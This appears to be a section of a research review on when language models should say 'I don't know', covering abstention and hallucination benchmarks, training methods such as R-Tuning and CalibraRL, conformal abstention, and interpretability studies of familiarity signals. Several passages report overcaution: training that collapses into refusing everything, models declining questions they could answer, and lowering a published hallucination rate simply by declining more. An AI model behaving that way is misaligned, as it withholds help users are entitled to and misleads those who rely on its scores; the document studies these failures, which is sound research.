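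In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets. These included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details, subjective questions, and questions about outdated information. Abstention remained an unsolved problem, and making models larger did little to help. Training models to reason reduced their abstention by 24 per cent on average, and the drop occurred even in maths and science, which such training covers.

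Yona and colleagues suggest that this training rewards persistence, so a model finishes its line of reasoning when it should stop. The model may do this even when it has detected that something is wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still not say so.

### Concepts that do not exist

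*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a test built from 62,411 invented concepts. A program made their names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, it merged "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". It also invented names for events, such as the "Battle for Wagner". The researchers discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

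A question about an invented concept has a false premise, so every model should decline it. The invented names resemble real ones, so the wording offers few clues that the concept doesn't exist. The model has to detect that it has nothing stored under that name, which makes this a better test of self-knowledge than the question about Armstrong.

The table shows how often models treated invented technical terms as real.

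| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always recognised that an invented term was not real when the question raised the possibility, yet it explained the meaning of 42 per cent of the invented terms. Boundary awareness can therefore be fragmented, as knowledge can. Some of these explanations may be reasonable, though. For example, a reader could fairly guess that the invented term "hemophilia lymphoma" means lymphoma in someone with haemophilia.

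Neither larger size nor specialist training reliably helped. Llama 3.3 70B explained nearly twice as many invented terms as a smaller Llama model. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B treated 47 per cent of invented medical terms as real, compared with 90 per cent for the general version. But a legal model based on Mistral 7B did worse than the original, treating 90 per cent of invented legal terms as real, compared with 64 per cent.

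The models built to think did poorly overall, as in AbstentionBench, but longer thinking was not the cause. When GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, was switched from a low to a medium thinking setting, the share of invented terms it explained fell from 55 to 41 per cent, excluding replies in which it never finished thinking. The models built to think also differed from the others in many other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing one model before and after it is trained to think.

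Jung and Gonen propose testing models on invented concepts as a stand-in for rare real ones, which are hard to collect and grade in large numbers. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with those for rare concepts (0.78) and much less with those for common ones (0.31). A model that often answers questions about invented diseases is therefore likely to answer questions about rare ones too. But a model should describe a rare disease if it has accurate information about it, so abstention rates for invented concepts cannot show whether a model declines the right questions. Several of the models that declined most invented concepts also declined more of the common ones.

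The researchers read 64 replies that declined to answer and found that 17 per cent still contained false claims. Qwen 3 8B, for example, correctly doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", but then described a supposed derailment in 2017 that had grounded one of the airline's planes.

Web search often helps, according to Jung and Gonen, probably because a search for an invented name finds nothing. It should help less with rare names that appear on a few pages, or in languages with less material online. Some hospitals and government bodies cannot let a model search, for privacy or security reasons. Yona and colleagues add that a low error rate with search may show only that the search worked, not that the model knew when it needed to.

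### How often current models answer wrongly

Most of the questions in AbstentionBench have no straightforward answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead uses difficult questions that do have answers, so a model should decline only if it doesn't know the answer. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, which compares models from different companies. Their original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search.

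The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a threshold of 50 per cent. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Right answers do not appear in this formula. The rate is the share of questions a model got wrong out of those it did not get right, and a little arithmetic converts it into a share of all questions:

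share of all questions answered wrongly = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is 50 per cent, although it got only 10 per cent of all the questions wrong.

The table combines Artificial Analysis' spring 2026 figures from *AA-Omniscience* with its late 2026 figures from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from an earlier Artificial Analysis page. For every model except Gemini 4 Carbon, the last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and the net score, and rounding could change the hallucination rates by several points.

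| Model | Date | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Spring 2026 | 55% | 33 | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | 45–66% | 43–64 | 1.4–2.3% | 4.2% |

The figure for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, who treats it as the share of all factual questions that the model gets wrong. The true share is lower. Voss also reports that this was the lowest rate among models with at least 45 per cent accuracy. Carbon's net score cannot be above 64, the third-highest on the list, which limits its accuracy to about 66 per cent. Within that range, it answered about one question in 40 to 70 wrongly. (Voss calls the model unreleased, but Google had made it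 public three days earlier, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*.)

The minimum accuracy matters because a model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest rate in late 2026, at 8 per cent.

The spring and late 2026 versions are not directly comparable. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. The best accuracy rose from 57 to 79 per cent, which therefore probably understates the progress. The lowest hallucination rate fell from 17 to 4 per cent. Removing easy questions should affect this rate less, because correct answers don't count towards it.

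Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon reached low error rates in different ways. Fable answers more questions correctly, but it gives wrong answers to more than half of the rest. Carbon answers fewer correctly but rarely gives a wrong answer. Google seems to have changed how its models handle such questions quickly, since the hallucination rate was about 49 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, which was released to selected users in September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement to lower hallucination.

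Argon got this result at its highest thinking setting, so thinking does not have to cause the drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found. That conclusion covers only questions about facts the model lacks. A model could be good at declining those questions and still miss a false premise or a missing detail in others, and AA-Omniscience would not reveal it.

Companies now have more reason to work on the problem. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the hallucination rate makes up 5 per cent of its widely followed overall index, and accuracy on the same questions 10 per cent. This is close to the penalties in the main benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues called for. But a model can lower its hallucination rate either by recognising its errors better or just by declining more often, and the published rate does not separate the two.

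### Training models to say "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, was an early attempt to teach models to abstain. Researchers ask a model a large set of questions and grade its answers. They then fine-tune it on the same questions, each paired with the correct answer if the model got it right or "I don't know" if it got it wrong.

Because R-Tuning grades only one attempt per question, a lucky guess puts a question in the known group, and a badly formatted answer puts one in the unknown group. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove these doubtful cases with GeoDe, a method that uses a probe of the model's internal activity to estimate whether it knows each answer. GeoDe trains the model only on the quarter of questions where the probe's estimate is clearest.

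They trained models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on three other sets: Natural Questions (real search queries), SciQ (science exam questions) and SimpleQA. The reliability score in the table combines how well a model keeps answering questions it originally got right with how well it declines those it got wrong, and is low if the model does badly at either.

| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
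|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, told to decline if unsure | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, told to decline if unsure | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

GeoDe beats earlier methods on unfamiliar questions, as An and colleagues emphasise, but its gains over a simple instruction to decline are less encouraging. For Qwen3, GeoDe improved on the instruction by 14 points on TriviaQA but by only about 2 points on each of the other question sets. Llama gained far more on SciQ because it had almost never declined those questions when given only the instruction.

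On Natural Questions, R-Tuning made Llama more cautious but gave it the same reliability score as the instruction had. The part of the score for answering known questions fell from 61 to 47, while the part for declining unknown ones rose from 56 to 78.

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *CalibraRL* (2026) that this scoring treats every refusal alike. They found that Llama 3 8B sometimes declined questions that it usually got right when it did answer.

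CalibraRL therefore sets the reward for declining by looking at the model's other attempts at the same question. Let q be the probability, given those attempts, that the model would be right less than half the time when it answers. With the default settings, which treat all success rates as equally likely beforehand, the reward for declining is:

q − 0.5

If the model's other attempts include one right answer and four wrong ones, q is 0.89 and the reward for declining is 0.39. With four right answers and one wrong one, it is −0.39. The method also penalises wrong answers more if the model gave them high probability. Across two models and three sets of questions, it cut calibration error by 31 per cent on average. The models also received documents with each question, so some refusals may be due to information missing from the documents rather than gaps in the model's own knowledge.

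*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with a simpler option, training a separate selector to decide which of the unchanged model's answers to release. The selector was a modified copy of the same model, Qwen3-14B, trained on 8,000 graded answers. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and a refusal 0, so answering had a better expected score than refusing only when the chance of being right was above the threshold t. All the training used TriviaQA. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and gives wrong answers as a share of the questions each system answered.

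| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong | Score | Natural Questions: answered | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Model's own P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
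| Declining everything | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, using the selector led to more answers and fewer errors than using the model's own P(True). On Natural Questions, no method did better than declining every question. The selector still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well there (AUROC 0.79, compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA), but its probabilities were too high because the researchers had calibrated them on TriviaQA. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than 35 per cent of its answers should have been wrong, but 46 per cent were.

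Strict grading explains part of this failure. The automatic grader marked an answer right only if it exactly matched a listed one. Of 150 responses reviewed from both sets, 40 were right but had been marked wrong. Correcting these raised the selector's score on Natural Questions to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it does better or worse than declining every question.

The reinforcement learning results varied too much between training runs to show which version of the reward worked best. Every version made the model decline far more often, so the hard part was teaching it which questions to decline.

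### How training can collapse into refusal

Training can push a model to refuse every question when wrong answers are penalized and most of its answers are wrong, because refusing everything then raises its score.

Some common forms of reinforcement learning make it hard for a model that declines too often to recover. They generate several attempts at a question and reinforce those that earn more reward than the group's average. If every attempt declines, all of them earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question, even if it could have answered correctly. CalibraRL has the same problem, because its adjusted reward requires at least some attempts to answer.

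A model that never declines has the opposite problem. As Terven and colleagues point out, raising the threshold lowers the reward of all its attempts equally, so the penalty no longer makes the model more cautious. Training has to begin with a model that sometimes answers and sometimes declines the same question.

Teaching a model to refuse questions about rare subjects can also make it evasive about common ones, or less helpful in tasks such as coding. Yona and colleagues recommend measuring how much such training harms a model's other abilities.

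### Promising a level of accuracy

A developer can also choose when a system declines without retraining the model. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, adapt conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to make promises about new ones. It works as follows:

1. Collect n questions with known answers, and record the model's answer to each and how uncertain it was.
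2. Choose the share of questions to answer, 1 − α, and set a cut-off so that about this share of the recorded uncertainties fall below it.
3. Answer a new question only if the model's uncertainty is below the cut-off.

If new questions resemble the old ones, the system will answer a share between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The method also gives a minimum for how often its answers will be right:

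P(right, given that it answers) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

Here c is the number of questions, out of n, that the model got right, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those right answers that fall below the cut-off.

Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and the developer wants it to answer half of all questions. If 80 per cent of the right answers fall below the uncertainty cut-off, the minimum accuracy is 0.8 / 0.501 × 0.6, or about 96 per cent. If the model's uncertainty is unrelated to whether its answers are right, only half of the right answers fall below the cut-off, and the minimum is about 60 per cent, no better than answering everything. The method measures how useful the confidence signal is, but the signal has to come from the model. Xu and colleagues built theirs from changes in the model's internal activity, and the answers it let through were right 75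 per cent of the time on average across six datasets.

The guarantee also depends on new questions coming from the same mix as the old ones. A cut-off set on trivia carries no guarantee for medical questions, as the selector's results on Natural Questions illustrate. The formula also uses the sample accuracy (c/n) as if it were the model's true accuracy, so the minimum is only approximate when the sample is small.

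### Self-knowledge or a list of risky topics

A model could make fewer errors by learning to decline any question about minor politicians, obscure villages or exact dates. Most models find these questions hard, so the rule would work quite well, even on unfamiliar datasets. But the model would decline obscure questions it could have answered correctly, and confidently give wrong answers to some questions that look easy.

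Yona and colleagues warn about this possibility, such as a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something rare. They also explain that training on fixed examples encourages it, because an "I don't know" label is correct only for a particular model at a particular time. If a developer reuses the labels to train a model that has since learned the facts, they become a list of topics to avoid, and the model learns to deny knowledge it has.

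The transfer results mostly fit this less flattering explanation. Qwen3's improvement largely disappeared outside TriviaQA. The selector's ability to rank answers did carry over between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but both consist of short factual questions and probably share the same signs of difficulty. The selector also receives the proposed answer, so it can reject one that looks implausible without any information about the model that produced it. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models also fits this explanation, since P(IK) mostly reflected how hard a question was in general.

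Researchers could better test whether a model knows its limits by teaching a trained model some of the obscure facts it had been declining to give. A model with self-knowledge should start to answer questions about those facts and keep declining similar questions about facts it wasn't taught. A model that had only learned which topics are risky would keep declining both.

### Declining or hedging

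Yona and colleagues doubt that better training will solve the problem. They conjecture that models lack the information to separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough, so eliminating errors will always mean withholding many right answers. They call this loss the utility tax.

They illustrate the tax by simulating a model that gets 25 per cent of its answers wrong. Its confidence is well calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5 per cent, the model has to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it still has to withhold about 28 per cent, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was usually between 0.70 and 0.85. The percentages withheld also depend on how the simulated confidence levels are spread, so they are only a rough guide to a real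 model.

In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini missed about a quarter of the right answers it could have given because it declined to answer, and more than half of the answers it did give were still wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon fits this pattern less easily. On AA-Omniscience, between 95 and 98 per cent of the answers it gave were right, and it still answered at least 45 per cent of all the questions correctly. Yona and colleagues found that none of the leading models they compared on a version of SimpleQA combined high accuracy with few errors. Carbon comes closer to that combination, but it may be withholding many right answers. If it could have matched Fable's 79 per cent accuracy by answering everything, it withheld between 16 and 43 per cent of the right answers it could have given. Running Carbon on the same questions with an instruction to guess would show how many it withholds.

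Yona and colleagues propose that models express their uncertainty faithfully instead of declining to answer. A model's wording should match how consistent its answers are. "I am confident" should mean that it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" that it might well give a conflicting one. Suppose a model is 60 per cent confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. Declining them all would avoid 40 errors but lose 60 right answers. Hedging would keep the right answers and warn users that each of the 100 might be wrong.

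They argue that this goal is more achievable because a model's words need to match only its own internal state, not the outside world. Current models do this badly, and often sound sure of answers they would change on another attempt. Some studies they cite have improved this with prompting or fine-tuning, and others have found that reasoning models express their confidence better, even while making more errors.

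One objection, similar to Xing's, is that users prefer confident answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be brief and specific, such as a note beside one date or one line of code. Another objection is that models may already hold a signal that separates truth from error, but researchers cannot yet read it. Yona and colleagues agree that the signal is worth looking for, but doubt that it covers every rare fact. They cite a study in which training models to confess their faults worked for deliberate rule-breaking but not for hallucinations. That result could also mean that the training failed to draw on a signal that was there.

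A more serious weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. The chatbot that always gives people in Scotland the rule for England would sound certain even if it expressed its confidence faithfully. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge will fix them. The hedge in the example of the 100 answers is also accurate only because the model's confidence is calibrated. If just 30 of those answers were right, the same hedge would still match the model's confidence but would mislead the user. Post-training often makes models overconfident, and Yona and colleagues list preventing this as an open problem.

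Hedging also leaves the decision to the user, which is reasonable if they can check the answer. When a mistake could be dangerous, as with a lift's weight limit, a model that is only 60 per cent sure should tell the user to read the plate on the lift wall.

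## Signs of ignorance inside the model

A model can decline or hedge when it should only if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Researchers have found several such differences in models' internal activity. It is harder to show that a model uses them, or that they reflect gaps in its own knowledge.

### Probes, features and ablations

A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a model's activity at one layer and token as it processes text. A probe predicts some property from these numbers. To build one that detects errors, researchers record hidden states from many graded answers and fit a weight to each number, so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. If the sum also separates right from wrong answers it was not fitted on, the hidden state contains information about correctness. But the probe is not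 part of the model, so its success does not show that the model uses that information.

A probe can find only a property that researchers have labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state h from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns, called features:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a fixed starting point. Training penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one token. Researchers then read passages in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "unfamiliar name". The label is their interpretation, and the feature may also respond to something they have not noticed.

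An ablation tests whether the model uses a component or feature by removing it, as Elhelo and colleagues did when they switched off components. Steering strengthens a feature by adding more of its pattern to the hidden state. Unlike probes, these experiments can show cause and effect, but they can also mislead. Removing almost any component does some damage, so researchers have to compare the result with random removals. Another component may do the same job and hide the effect of the removal. Steering can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

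### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group but not the other across all four subjects. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown names was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", altered titles of a real film and a real song.

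The researchers asked the assistant version of the two-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused almost all of them. When they removed the feature's direction from the weights, it refused far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. The autoencoders had learned these features from the raw model, so post-training seems to have connected refusal to a signal that was already there.

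The unknown-name feature also affected recall. Later parts of the network normally attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and strengthening the feature made them attend to the name less.

The added pattern was about twice the size of the model's normal activity in those layers, so these were strong interventions. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers asked the small model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little. A signal that strongly affects whether a model refuses can therefore have little effect on what it reports about itself.

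Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that could predict errors when a model does answer. The best one they found in an earlier Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news reports in which the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so it seems to represent unknowns in general, including things other people don't know.

### Refusal as the default

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used features to build a more readable approximation of the model, traced which features affected which others, and checked the results by changing activity in the real model.

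Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name, so it apologised and said it could find no record of him. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". The researchers then repeated the Batkin question with the known-answer features artificially activated, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

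A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact that a user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, it said it could not confidently name one. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and they helped to suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned down the known-answer features far enough, the model refused to answer. It seems to have treated a familiar name as a sign that it knew the answer.

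Someone who recognises a neighbour's face may feel sure he knows her name until he has to say it. He can then notice that nothing comes to mind. The model instead produced a plausible title once it had started to answer.

The account is incomplete. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those.

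### Errors that look like recall

A larger experiment found the same problem as the Karpathy example. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model complete 12,293 factual statements. They sorted the errors by how much each depended on the subject's name. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly links Obama with Chicago. If it knows nothing about Brenda Johnston, it might give "Portland" as her birthplace simply because Portland is a city.

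To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked information from flowing from the name to the end of the sentence. They called an error "associated" if this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average right answer. The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers in Llama, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
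|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A page-view count, which uses nothing from inside the model, did almost as well as the probes on unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether what it recalls is true. The way they sorted the errors guarantees some resemblance between associated errors and right answers, but not that probes elsewhere in the network will fail. The probes also partly worked, since 0.69 is well above chance.

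The researchers then trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while still answering those it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82 per cent of the unassociated errors but only 28 per cent of the associated ones. It also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had originally got right, almost the same rate as for associated errors. Training it directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate only to 33 per cent.

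Associated errors were most common for popular subjects, at 14 per cent of completions. Even for these subjects, unassociated errors were more common, at 34 per cent. A familiarity signal can therefore detect many errors, but it is least useful for the subjects people probably ask about most.

### Answering despite the signs

Models also answer questions that nobody could answer from the information available. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network behind this behaviour in ten models with three to 14 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions, half of them answerable, from each of three datasets:

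- KUQ, whose unanswerable questions concern matters such as unsolved problems and future events
- SQuAD 2.0, where the model has to answer from a passage that may not contain the answer
- MuSiQue, where the answer requires several documents, one of which may be missing

Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. The researchers collected 17 tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated all the others as the start of an answer. They then calculated a margin:

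Δ = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

The model leans towards answering when Δ is zero or more, and towards abstaining when Δ is below zero. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases.

The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. It separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and datasets. But it still favoured answering for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions. The models had some information about which questions were unanswerable but often did not act on it.

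Each part of the network contributes to the margin, so the researchers could look for the parts that mattered most. They attached an adjustable gate to each component on a shortlist and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the gates to open, and in another to close. Components whose gates resisted the push formed what they call the commit-abstain circuit, typically about 5 per cent of the network.

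Components that the researchers describe as promoting commitment to an answer appeared earlier than those promoting abstention. By 70 per cent of the way through the network, an average of 2.5 had appeared for every one promoting abstention. The margin in favour of answering grew until about the 80 per cent point, whether or not the model eventually abstained. It then fell sharply on the unanswerable questions that the model declined, but kept rising for a while on those it answered. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the late push towards abstention is often too weak to overturn the earlier push towards an answer.

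In the ablations, removing the commitment components changed 31.7 per cent of all decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4 per cent the other way. If these components simply pushed the model to answer, removing them should have made it abstain more. Their removal also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random removals. The gates select components that favour answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so the components may mainly help the model tell the two kinds of question apart.

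Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold made models answer fewer of the unanswerable test questions (20 per cent, down from 30) but also decline more of the answerable ones (42 per cent, up from 32). The total number of errors barely changed, so the models had become more cautious without getting better at choosing when to abstain.

A small added classifier did better. It used the separate contributions of the circuit's components, instead of only their sum, to decide whether the model should answer. This raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2 to 81.4 per cent. Some of the gain may come from a better cut-off, because the comparison used a fixed cut-off of zero. But the AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, also rose from 0.78 to 0.86. On two new datasets, and with two larger models included, the classifier improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points.

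Most of the improvement from the classifier came from models answering more of the answerable questions. The share of these that they wrongly declined fell from 32 to 13 per cent. Given equal numbers of each kind of question, the published figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions they answered fell only from about 30 to 25 per cent.

Some of those answers may also be reasonable. One KUQ question labelled unanswerable is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B answered that data sharing and engagement could. That answer is overconfident about an open research question, but hardly an invented fact.

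The study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. Its unanswerable questions provide little evidence about self-knowledge, because every model should decline them.

### Right answers that models do not give

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied questions with known answers. They found that the clearest sign of an error was at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares a probe at those words with the best result from two methods based on the model's output, token probabilities and P(True). The figures are AUROCs for the assistant versions of the two models.

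| Model and questions | Token probabilities | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. The probe's choices made little difference when Mistral already answered mostly correctly, but they raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question on which the model usually gave a wrong answer or had no clear favourite.

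In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test, since a probe that flags a wrong answer may have detected only that the model was unsure. They asked three models about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They measured knowledge by pairing every right answer with every wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

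On average, scores from a probe gave a K 40 per cent higher than the best scores based on the model's output. For example, if the output ranked 50 per cent of the pairs correctly, a 40 per cent improvement would mean that the probe ranked 70 per cent correctly. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. For example, Gemma never output Volvo Buses as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus. Its usual answer was BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The probe still gave Volvo Buses the highest score.

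Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, while choosing the answer with the highest probability gave 22.3 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32 per cent if the right answer had always been among the choices.

These results concern hidden knowledge, which is almost the opposite of hidden awareness of ignorance. If Gemma has the fact about the bus, its failure is like that of a person who knows the word that ends in "mt" but can't recall it.

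### From a signal to self-knowledge

Findings like these make it tempting to argue as follows:

1. A probe can predict from a model's hidden states that its answer will be wrong.
2. The hidden states therefore contain a signal of what the model does not know.
3. A model knows whatever its hidden states contain.
4. Therefore, the model knows that it does not know.

The third step is false as a general rule. A doctor can detect anaemia in a patient's blood, but the patient may have no idea that she is anaemic, because detecting it takes a laboratory and someone trained to read the results. A probe likewise learns to read a model's internal states from thousands of answers that someone else has graded, and the model may have nothing that does the same job.

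The second step is doubtful too, because a probe may pick up the style or difficulty of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with simple predictions based on features of the prompt, including how obscure its subject was. Using the hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models suggested the same problem.

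Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem because the difficulty is the same for all of them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that once question difficulty was taken into account, hidden states from early in a model's reasoning did little to help predict which questions it would get right, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The rankings of Gekhman and colleagues have the same advantage.

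The wording of an answer can reveal whether it is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten visible features of a generated answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The paper also includes a task without such clues, in which a model judges where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. Wrong positions look no different from right ones. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, both were close to chance. The probe therefore detected some information that the output did not reveal, in a case where the model had partly worked out the answer.

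A general sense of ignorance should also carry over from one subject to another. When Orgad and colleagues moved probes between ten datasets, the probes rarely did better than the model's token probabilities, except between tasks that needed similar skills. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that most of the patterns for correctness on different tests were nearly unrelated. When they used the pattern from science questions to choose the ending of an everyday story, accuracy was 11 to 27 points lower than when they used the model's probabilities. This fits the evidence that models can store the same fact separately for different tasks. It makes a single internal "I don't know" signal unlikely, though models could still have self-knowledge that is just as fragmented.

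Interventions can show which signals a model uses. Changing the features for unfamiliar names changes whether the model answers, so the model does use them. But the Karpathy example and the associated errors show that this signal can be wrong about the particular fact. Probes for correctness are often more accurate, but choosing an answer with a probe does not show that the model itself uses the information the probe detects.

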